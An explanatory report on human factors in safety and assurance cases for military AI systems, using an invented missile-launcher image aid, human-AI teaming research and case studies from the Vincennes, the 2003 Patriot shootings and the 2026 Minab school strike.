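# Human factors in assurance cases for military AI systems

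## What is an assurance case, and what does it have to say about people?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated setting. When the main claim is that the system is acceptably safe, engineers call the argument a safety case. Defence organisations now want such arguments for AI systems. Much of a military AI system's output, unlike a boiler's, is information, such as a flagged image or a recommended plan. This information often has no effect until a person acts on it, so a case that covers only the software leaves out the person's part in the outcome.

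*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Such disasters led to the recommendation that a hazardous system should have an explicit argument for its safety. Under older, prescriptive rules, a developer followed a set process and the regulator took compliance as the sign of a safe product, whereas a safety case requires the developer to explain why the product is safe. The practice has since spread to rail, cars, aviation, medical devices and defence.

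### The parts, and how engineers draw them

A claim is a true-or-false statement that needs support from narrower claims or evidence. Evidence consists of observations that bear on the claim, such as test results, analyses and inspection reports. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Context specifies what the words in a claim refer to, such as which version of the system and which site. An assumption is a statement that the author takes as true without trying to prove it.

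Many engineers draw these parts as a diagram, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains the rules, published in the *GSN Community Standard Version 3* (2021). That standard and its predecessor, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018), both use a fictional factory press as their teaching example. Four shapes from the example show how the notation works. The top shape is a rectangle, which represents a claim, in this case that the press is acceptably safe to operate in a particular plant. An arrow with a hollow head connects it to a context box beside it, which refers to the description of how staff run the press. An arrow with a solid head connects it to a second rectangle below, which contains the claim that the designers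 have sufficiently reduced the danger of an operator's hands getting caught in the drive machinery. The shape below that is a circle, which represents evidence and contains the name of an inspection report.

The full drawing has more steps, to explain how an inspection report relates to the safety of people's hands. The drive belts sit inside a safety cage, and the report supports a claim that the design gives adequate protection. This drawing has no assumptions, but one would appear as an oval marked with the letter A, also on a hollow-headed arrow. Solid-headed arrows show what supports a claim, while hollow-headed arrows show only how to understand the claim or what the author has assumed.

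Assurance arguments are inductive, as Hawkins explains, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The evidence does not prove the claim but makes it more or less probable, depending on the reasons that link the two. Suppose a model finds 95 launchers in 100 images in a hypothetical test. This result supports a claim about the model in service only if there is reason to think that the images in service, and the people looking at them, will resemble those in the test.

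The case itself can also be a badly flawed document. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case was full of errors and called it essentially a paperwork exercise. He wanted safety cases to be about managing risk, "not assuming safety". As a remedy, *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), recommends looking for evidence against the system as well as for it; a team that finds no evidence against it has probably not looked hard enough.

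### Outputs and outcomes

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a useful starting point for American military AI. It is a proposal written mostly by staff of the Defense Department's AI office. It uses the same top-level claim for every system, that within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks".

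The top-level claim is about "outcomes", whereas Kapusta and colleagues define an AI system as something that generates outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Later sections will return to an invented example of an aid that scans overhead images and flags possible missile launchers for an analyst. Its output is a box drawn on a picture. The intended outcome is presumably that commanders know where the launchers are and that nobody fires on a fuel truck by mistake. If the analyst accepts a wrong flag, the outcome can be a disaster even though the model did no worse than its measured error rate. Even a very accurate model achieves nothing if the analyst has stopped paying attention to its flags. A case for the top-level claim therefore already has to cover what people do with the outputs, whether or not its author intended that.

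Kapusta and colleagues do not state this explicitly. They want developers to document how the AI and humans interact, but they mention operator training only in passing, alongside maintenance, as an example of "other activities" that might keep a fielded system in order. Their definitions nevertheless suggest it, because they measure effectiveness by mission requirements and count damage to mission outcomes as a harm.

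The "defined scope" in the claim is close to what engineers call the operating envelope, the conditions in which there is evidence that the system works acceptably. Some standards call it the operational design domain. Developers of a self-driving car can list many of these conditions in advance, such as weather, road types and speeds. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a list is hard to write for military command, partly because an adversary is trying to disrupt the conditions. It is still worth making the scope as specific as possible. Guidance in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats "acceptably safe" as a weaker claim than "acceptably safe to operate within" a named operating concept.

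The envelope, meaning the conditions for which there is evidence, should cover how rested users are and how much time they have, as well as the weather. If testers tried the launcher aid only with rested analysts who had ten minutes per image (another invented example), a tired analyst with forty seconds is outside the envelope.

### The human decision environment

Human factors is the study of how people perform with equipment, and the design of equipment, tasks and training to suit them. In a military AI system, it has to examine the whole setting in which an AI output becomes an action: the people, interface, time, information, training, orders and organisation. This report calls that setting the human decision environment, which is a working description and not a standard term. The closest term in the sources is Richard and colleagues' "deployed system", which means AI agents and operators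 together with their organisational context.

Each element can change the result even when the software stays the same, and a model's accuracy score measures none of them. The launcher aid might have one analyst on duty or three. The display might show a confidence score or only the box. The analyst may have access to a second source, such as a radar image, but may not have time to open it. Training may have covered the aid's typical mistakes or only its menus. Standing orders may require a second opinion before a flag goes up the chain, while in practice the organisation may reward the shift that clears its queue fastest.

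### What the human does

The person's task determines how much an assurance case depends on them and what kind of evidence would help. Kapusta and colleagues separate decision support from more autonomous systems with humans in, on or out of the loop. For an argument about people, it is easier to sort systems by the human's task.

A decision aid supplies information or advice, and a person decides and acts. The launcher aid is one example. Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched in June 2026, is another, going by its announcement. Richard and colleagues describe it as a set of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. An assurance case for a decision aid needs evidence about the decisions people make with its help.

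A system that acts with approval prepares an action and carries it out once somebody agrees. The launcher aid would be such a system if it also drafted an order to send a drone for a closer look and transmitted the order when the analyst clicked "accept". The human task is reduced to saying yes or no, and the main concern is whether people say no when they should.

A supervised system acts on its own within limits while a person watches and can step in. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a commander who gives an uncrewed ground vehicle a purpose and bounds, then lets it carry out, without continuous control, its part of a mission to save a soldier's life. Supervision takes more than an operator's presence. According to Richard and colleagues, the supervisor needs a usable mental picture of what the system is doing, what it is likely to do next and where it stops performing reliably.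 They say the supervisor also needs awareness of the situation, the authority to intervene and enough time to do so before the damage is done.

The boundaries between the kinds of system are less firm in practice than in their definitions. Richard and colleagues sketch a system that keeps reassigning tasks as the status of military units changes, at a pace set by the machine and not by the number of staff. They argue that once officers approve nearly everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. A sensible assurance case would classify a system by what people do with it when they are busy.

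### Three questions about people

The first question is about operator performance, or how well the people who work directly with the system do their jobs with it in realistic conditions. For the launcher aid, this means the quality of what the analyst passes on.

The next consideration is trust, meaning what people do with an output (follow it, check it or reject it) more than what they say they feel about it. Good average performance can hide a problem with trust, since an analyst who accepts every flag will do well as long as the flags are right. Approval records can hide it too. Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise both as a system becomes more reliable and as approval becomes routine, and the log looks the same in both cases.

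Another human factor is command authority, the lawful power to order or forbid an action. The commander who holds it is usually not the operator. An analyst might perform well and trust the aid appropriately, while the commander receives a finished list of targets and has no practical way to question it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" does not adequately describe what is needed, and that authority is preserved when a system's outputs stay advisory and people can contest them, trace their origins and interrupt what follows.

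Even careful work on assurance can easily overlook all three. Dstl's guide has chapters on requirements, hardware, data, algorithms, integration, systems and adversaries, but none on operators. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and sorted the assumptions behind them into four groups. They assessed methods for three of the groups but not the fourth, which concerns human supervision. Their reasons for leaving it out are reasonable. The evidence would have to come from experiments with human subjects, which their review did not cover, and nobody can judge whether an operator relies on a system appropriately without a stable baseline for the system's performance. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on AI systems with physical bodies, does better. It includes the authority structure in the top-level claim and gives human interaction its own subclaim.

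### Context, assumption or claim

Suppose the team behind the launcher aid draws its case with a context box near the top that reads "a trained analyst reviews every flag". Under SCSC's rules, a context statement applies to the whole argument beneath its claim, and nothing in that argument should contradict it. The rules also allow a solid arrow from a claim to evidence, but never from a context box or an assumption to evidence. So although the statement may well be true, the drawing has no place beneath the box for a trial of how well analysts review flags.

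Hawkins's worked example, an insulin infusion pump, shows how natural it is to leave user error out of a claim. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and a context box defines routine use as use according to the user's guide. This is a good way to bound the claim, but it excludes anyone who misreads the guide. Hawkins's method has later stages in which the team looks for challenges to each step, and it adds a separate argument about operation, but a team that stops at the first diagram will have neither.

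Relabelling the statement as an assumption would help a little. SCSC warned in Version 2 against using context boxes for information that is meant to support a claim, and the analyst's review is such information because the safety of the aid depends on it. An oval marked A would at least show that nobody has proved the statement. But an assumption still counts as finished and gets no further argument, and Version 3 expressly lets authors make assumptions about users. A reviewer can challenge parts of a case with counter-evidence, but will do so only if they already suspect a problem. The UK Ministry of Defence expects project teams to replace early assumptions with evidence as testing proceeds, which is good advice, but the notation does not enforce it.

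A claim can be about the analyst, such as "analysts on a night shift, with two minutes per image, reject at least nine in ten wrong flags" (the numbers are invented). This claim could turn out to be false, and it needs support beneath it. If it has none, GSN uses a hollow diamond on the bottom edge of the claim's rectangle to show that the argument is unfinished. The Ministry's guidance warns that omissions are harder to spot than faults in what is on the page, and the diamond makes this omission visible.

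Not every fact about people needs this treatment, since an argument has to stop somewhere. The analysts' ability to read the language of the display, for example, can probably stay in a context box. A reasonable test is whether the top-level claim would fail if the statement were false, and whether the statement could plausibly be false on a difficult night. The review of flags meets both conditions.

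A claim can also rest on weak evidence. For example, the team could fill the circle with a certificate that every analyst has passed the course. The Ministry ranks arguments from staff competence in the lowest of its four classes, below formal proof, statistical analysis and independent review. A trial in which testers slip wrong flags into the queue and count how many get past the analysts would belong in the second class, statistical analysis.

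## Why does good technical performance not settle whether the system is safe to use?

Test scores for an AI model describe its outputs, but harm comes from the outputs that people act on. How many wrong outputs people act on depends on who checks them and in what conditions. The launcher aid illustrates how large this effect can be, though all the figures for it below are invented.

### The launcher aid in numbers

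An overhead survey covers 1,000 vehicles, 50 of which are missile launchers. The aid flags 45 of the launchers. Its false-alarm rate is 4%, so it also flags 38 of the other 950 vehicles, such as fuel trucks. An analyst reviews each of the 83 flags and either accepts it, which nominates the vehicle as a launcher, or rejects it.

Analysts accept 95% of the true flags, or about 43. With plenty of time, they also accept 20% of the false flags, or about 8. Under time pressure, they accept 60%, or about 23. Wrong nominations nearly triple, and their share of all nominations rises from about one in seven to about one in three. The aid performs identically in both conditions. It classifies 957 of every 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its developer could truthfully report an accuracy of 95.7%.

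That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never flagged anything would score 95%. Launchers are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate produces almost as many false flags as true ones. If the developer had tested the aid on 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles, it would have produced 450 true flags and only 20 false ones. About one flag in 24 would be wrong in that test, compared with nearly half in the survey. Analysts may not check equally well in both settings. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, raised the same concern about trials of software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays. Fewer than 1% of screened patients have cancer, but the trial they discuss used a much higher proportion so that the trial would be reasonably short, which may have changed how the readers behaved.

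### The operator's error rate on the wrong images

The sum for the launcher aid is a case of a general formula:

rate of wrong action = rate of wrong outputs × chance that the operator accepts an output, given that it is wrong × chance that later checks miss it, given that it is wrong and the operator accepted it

For hurried analysts, the first two terms are 3.8% of vehicles and 60%. Multiplying them gives 2.3%, or 23 wrong nominations per 1,000 vehicles. If a supervisor catches half of these (another invented figure), about 11 get through. Each term is conditional on the failures before it, so the formula does not assume that the aid, the analyst and the supervisor make mistakes independently.

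The second term is easy to get wrong. Suppose analysts misjudge 5% of ordinary images in routine proficiency tests. Applying that rate to the 38 false flags gives about 2 wrong nominations, compared with 8 for unhurried analysts and 23 for hurried ones. A case built on this figure would understate the risk under time pressure by a factor of twelve. A reviewer might well miss the mistake, because 5% is an accurate error rate for ordinary images. But the 38 false flags are all vehicles that an image-recognition model misidentified as launchers, and some of them, such as a long truck half hidden under a net, will look like launchers to a person as well.

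Strigini and colleagues modelled the chance that a human reader and a machine both miss a cancer. If they examine the same film separately, that chance is the product of their individual miss rates plus a covariance term. The covariance is positive when films that are hard for the machine tend to be hard for people, and negative when each is good at the films that are hard for the other. Strigini and colleagues thought even this model was too optimistic, because they doubted that readers would work in the same way once they had seen the machine's marks. They preferred to use two human failure rates, one for cases where the machine succeeds and another for cases where it fails.

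The same split works for missed launchers, which the formula for wrong action leaves out. The aid finds 90% of launchers, and analysts wrongly reject 5% of those. It misses the other 10%, and analysts who look only at flagged vehicles will miss them all. The team therefore loses 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 100% = 14.5% of the launchers, or about 7 of the 50. If analysts also searched the rest of the image and found two in five of the launchers the aid had missed, the loss would drop to 10.5%, but no test of the aid alone would show this improvement.

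*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) notes that research on human-AI teams often assumes independent errors, which can be wrong when people and models share weaknesses, such as difficulty with particular visual artefacts. Medical data shows that this assumption can fail badly. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven clinical studies in which doctors recorded their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's, then gave a final answer. This order lets researchers separate the difficulty of a case from the influence of the AI's advice.

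One of the studies had 21 endoscopists diagnose 504 video clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI tool. Going by the published counts, the doctors' first answers were wrong 23% of the time overall, 14% where the AI was right and 48% where it was wrong. After they saw the AI's wrong advice, the 48% rose to 58%. The AI was wrong on 27% of the diagnoses, and the AI and the doctor's final answer were both wrong on 16%, compared with the estimate of about 6% from multiplying 27% by 23%.

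The link is not inevitable. In a study of spinal X-rays, again with a real AI system, doctors' first answers were wrong 22% of the time where the AI was wrong and 21% where it was right. That rests on only 64 wrong AI outputs, so it is weak evidence, but it does suggest that the overlap varies a lot by task and tool. A team cannot take a figure from someone else's study, however similar the equipment looks. (How to measure the overlap is a matter for the later section on testing operators.)

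Later checks raise the same problem. A second AI model added to check the first may well fail on the same images. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and four multimodal language models on 999 images in a study of synthetic legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between them, compared with only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. Suppose that two checkers are each wrong on 10% of images. If their errors were independent, the second would miss 10% of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.3 it would miss 37%, and with a correlation of 0.75 it would miss more than three-quarters. On these figures, a human supervisor is probably the better check, although a supervisor who sees the same image with the same box already drawn on it is less independent than people who judge images unaided.

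### Do people do better with AI?

A person and an AI working together can perform worse than the better of the two would alone, even though each could correct the other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger on decision tasks (g = −0.27), which include most of what an image analyst does.

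People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

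*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss in the 2024 analysis disappeared when only studies from 2022 and 2023 were included, but the loss has reappeared in newer work. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered only experiments with generative AI and reported 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from just 171 effect sizes, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. AI agents did nearly all of the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution. The 2024 analysis is also a closer match for the launcher aid, which classifies images and does not generate anything.

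Both analyses found very large differences between experiments and pooled different measures of performance. They are good evidence that adding a person to an AI does not automatically produce a better team, but they cannot be used to predict how a particular team will do. They also do not show how often people accept a wrong output, a number used in the formula.

A team can improve on average while getting worse on the cases where the AI is wrong. In the colorectal study, the doctors' accuracy rose from 77% to 80% after they saw the AI's advice. Their error rate fell from 14% to about 5% where the AI was right, but rose from 48% to 58% where it was wrong. This is a good trade if the two kinds of case have similar consequences. They do not for the launcher aid, because accepting a wrong flag could lead to an attack on a fuel truck and its driver. An assurance case that reported only the three-point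 gain would leave out the increase in errors where the AI was wrong.

Averages can also hide differences between people. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without a computer aid. On average the aid made no significant difference, but it helped the weaker readers and hindered the stronger ones. This is a problem for any organisation that gives its hardest cases to its best people.

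Campagner and colleagues found that the doctors with AI beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone in three of their seven studies. In the other four the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and doctors who overruled it were wrong more often than right. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", and suggest that strong AI can make people too ready to rely on it. Their own counts don't fit that explanation very well. Across the four studies, when the AI wrongly contradicted a correct diagnosis, doctors gave up their diagnosis only 14% of the time. When the AI rightly contradicted a wrong diagnosis, they stuck to it 66% of the time. The doctors' main problem was stubbornness. The four studies used simulated AI and made doctors commit to an answer first, so analysts who see the aid's box before they have formed a view might behave quite differently. (Why people accept or reject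 outputs comes up in the later section on trust.)

In theory, an aid might also leave people worse off than if they had worked alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models correlation neglect, the mistake of treating the AI's evidence as independent of one's own when the two overlap. A person who makes this mistake counts the shared evidence twice and becomes too confident in it. With no overlap, there is no penalty. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that a weak AI with a high overlap can make the person less accurate than they would be unaided, because it adds too little new information to make up for the double counting. This could easily happen with the launcher aid. When the analyst and the aid both identify a launcher from the same picture, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A radar image of the same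 vehicle would add more information.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive a threshold for the correlation between human and machine errors. Above it, they argue, no rule that combines the two answers according to their confidence can beat the better of the two. Their simple formula for the threshold holds only when the human and the machine are both barely better than guessing, so a project team can't rely on it with its own accuracy figures. It is much safer to rely on the general lesson that shared errors limit what a team can gain than on the exact threshold.

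### "No worse than what it replaces"

A developer might reply that people make mistakes too, so an AI system should be acceptable if it is no worse than the process it replaces. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, gives this argument some support. It accepts that a team might make its case by showing that the AI is no riskier than the older technology or human judgement it replaces. Its example is route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when a human planned the routes. The directive also requires teams to consider whether existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be appropriate to show that the new approach is "Globally At Least Equivalent" (GALE).

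The argument is reasonable, and demanding perfection from the machine would keep some bad manual processes in place. But it is hard to decide what to compare. The passage on risk covers AI that replaces something, whereas the launcher aid changes how analysts work without replacing them. The passage on targets fits better because it also covers AI that complements an existing approach, and the directive says elsewhere that assurance should consider the AI within the wider system. So the natural comparison is between analysts with the aid and analysts without it.

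The table adds an invented baseline to the earlier figures, in which analysts working at their usual pace without the aid find 40 launchers and wrongly nominate 10 other vehicles.

| Invented figures per 1,000 vehicles | Launchers nominated (of 50) | Other vehicles nominated | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alone, every flag accepted | 45 | 38 | 43 |
| Analysts with the aid, unhurried | 43 | 8 | 15 |
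| Analysts with the aid, hurried | 43 | 23 | 30 |
| Analysts without the aid, usual pace | 40 | 10 | 20 |

Two tests of the aid could each be carried out flawlessly and still give the wrong answer. A comparison of the aid alone with unaided analysts would favour the analysts, because the aid makes more than twice as many errors, but analysts with plenty of time do better on both counts when they use it. A trial with unhurried analysts would favour the aid, but if analysts are hurried in service, wrong nominations rise from 10 to 23.

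Tempo matters so much because speed is often the reason for buying the aid. If analysts can check each vehicle more quickly, their commanders will probably send them more images. If the hurried team got through 3,000 vehicles in the time the unaided team took over 1,000, it would nominate about 128 launchers and 68 other vehicles, compared with the unaided team's 40 and 10. Most of that increase would not show up in the error rate per vehicle. The risk owner, the named person who accepts the remaining risk, should decide whether the extra launchers justify the extra mistakes, and the case should present both totals.

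The fair comparison is between the team with the aid and the team without it, each at the tempo at which it will really work. This mixes the effect of the aid with the effect of hurry, and a trial at equal speed is worth running to separate them. But the risk owner is choosing between two ways of working, and speed is part of that choice. Comparing the teams at their real tempo can also favour the aid. If the enemy sets the pace, unaided analysts will be hurried too, and might find only 25 launchers while wrongly nominating 30 other vehicles. The hurried team with the aid is clearly better than that.

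Experiments of this kind are feasible. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) propose measuring how AI affects people's performance as a basis for deploying it. They tested three AI aids on ten historical patient cases with over 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to the *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) from TDAI, a data institute at Ohio State University. The small number of licensed nurses suggests that recruiting enough experienced analysts for a military version would be hard.

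The baseline can be a problem. If an organisation has never measured how often its unaided analysts nominate fuel trucks, "no worse" means very little. The old process may also have been unacceptable, which is presumably why the UK Ministry of Defence allows the equivalence argument only where the existing targets are still good enough.

The same total can also come from different patterns of error. Ten analysts working unaided will tend to make somewhat different mistakes, whereas an aid that mistakes one model of fuel truck for a launcher may do so in every unit that uses it. An adversary who discovers this can park those trucks where an attack would do the most political damage. The directive recommends that a relevant expert do additional checks on AI output that supports important or risky decisions. These checks belong in the third term of the formula, and they should be credited only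 for catching wrong flags that the aid raised and the analyst accepted.

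## What have accidents and recent operations shown about people working with these systems?

The launcher aid's figures are invented, but real inquiries have traced how people and military software fail when used together. The two best-documented cases, from 1988 and 2003, involve older automation that followed rules written by engineers. The two from 2026 involve newer AI tools, and there is much less public evidence about them. In all four, an assurance case could have contained a reasonable-sounding but false claim about people.

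### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that joins radar tracking, displays and missile control. Aegis correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily out of Bandar Abbas along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian identification code. But the crew told their captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

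The captain, Will Rogers, was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. He decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat from the air. The airport at Bandar Abbas handled both airliners and fighters, and the flight was harder to match to a timetable because it had left 27 minutes late. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. The ship could not listen in on civil air traffic control because it had no equipment for those frequencies apart from the distress channel.

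Early in the encounter, a crew member reported that the aircraft was sending a military code, but the recordings contain no such code from the airliner. The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought the operator had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. They believed that after this report, members of the team unconsciously fitted new information to the fighter they were expecting, and called this "scenario fulfillment". One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Rogers acknowledged him, but the other reports all indicated an attack.

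Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers had acted reasonably on what his crew told him. But a system that works as designed can still be badly designed for a crew under fire. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a small screen and compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report and asked for more human engineering of the displays.

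The false claim would have been something like "during a surface battle, the captain receives the altitude and identity of an aircraft as the system has recorded them". No test of the radar would have shown that this claim was false. The error was nearly the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. The system's output was right, so telling the crew to be more sceptical of it would have made things worse.

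### The Patriot shootings, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of the American Patriot air-defence system twice went along with its misidentification of a friendly aircraft. Patriot detects and classifies incoming objects and can fire at them automatically. On 23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning RAF Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two shootings, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

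The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Their screen showed a missile coming straight at them. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked other units' wider picture of the airspace. They made one check, an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply.

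The lack of a reply to the electronic challenge was much weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not have answered either. The UK Ministry of Defence's Board of Inquiry, which reported in 2004, found no evidence that the Tornado's transponder had worked at any point in the flight, and thought a power failure was the most likely explanation. An assurance case that counted the challenge as a safeguard would need to establish how often friendly transponders fail and what crews do when they get no reply.

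The Board listed several other contributing factors. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The crew had completed their training, but it focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. The Board also thought that if the crew had held their fire, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the system would have reclassified it.

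The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's overall performance in the war and reported in 2005 that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when there would be no time to deliberate. But Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, successfully by the Board's count, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile. For the launcher aid, the ratio was only 19 other vehicles to each launcher, and nearly half its flags were still wrong. The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

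It may not even be clear whether anyone decided to fire. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, says that in the events leading to the loss of the F/A-18, an officer ordered a battery to ready its launchers but did not order it to fire. The system was in automatic mode and had classified something as a missile, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

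In the Tornado case, the claim that failed was "the crew will recognise a wrong classification in the time available". The developers might have had genuine evidence for Patriot's performance against missiles on a test range, but that evidence did not cover a sky full of friendly aircraft watched by a crew with poor communications. The crew could not make up for this gap because they had little information against which to check the system's classification.

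### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab while it was in session. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and there is no final count.

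The software is Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff to plan and coordinate operations, including strikes. Early reports did not establish that Maven nominated the school. According to the most detailed later account, which the Los Angeles Times attributes to unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, the site was among the potential targets fed into Maven and "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day. Maven might have ranked the site highly, or planners might have used it to organise a list on which the school would have appeared anyway. In either case, the site was already mislabelled as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard when it was entered into Maven.

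The information needed to correct the label existed. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, but satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged them, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

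American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that the demand for such a large opening attack had left less time to finalise targets. Staff had once spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. According to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), a provincial governor said the school was hit an hour after the operation began. The Patriot crew had a minute because they thought a missile was coming at them. The time pressure on the people who prepared the Minab target seems instead to have come mainly from their own side's plan, so their commanders could in principle have eased it.

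The officials said that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said it was not uncommon for users to understand such tools differently from how the contract described them. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that staff had been relying on a check that the software did not perform, at least not in that form.

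Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site either. These teams' work includes mapping where civilians are and proposing less dangerous ways to strike. The Pentagon had cut them by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Their review had become routine but was not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the error.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on the record that a general from outside Central Command would investigate the school strike, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The findings of the earlier, preliminary review are public only through the press. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays the New York Times, says that Central Command built the target coordinates from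 outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) says that NPR separately confirmed that the review found the United States responsible. ARY News also says that the Pentagon "accepted responsibility", but the government had still not done so publicly in late September.

The full investigation remains unpublished, although officials have described it as all but complete for months. According to the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers plan to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said in October that the investigation was still going on. Reports of outdated intelligence are fairly solid, since several news organisations have learned about the preliminary review from their own sources. The finding that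 staff relied too heavily on AI is weaker, because it comes from unnamed people describing a document that nobody outside can check. The Straits Times repeats it but credits a Bloomberg News investigation, which probably drew on the same officials, so the repetition adds little support.

The main published findings by an official body come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported on 17 September. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime and that the United States was responsible for it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It said that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was a military objective went beyond negligence to recklessness. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also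 concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the US State Department rejected its findings.

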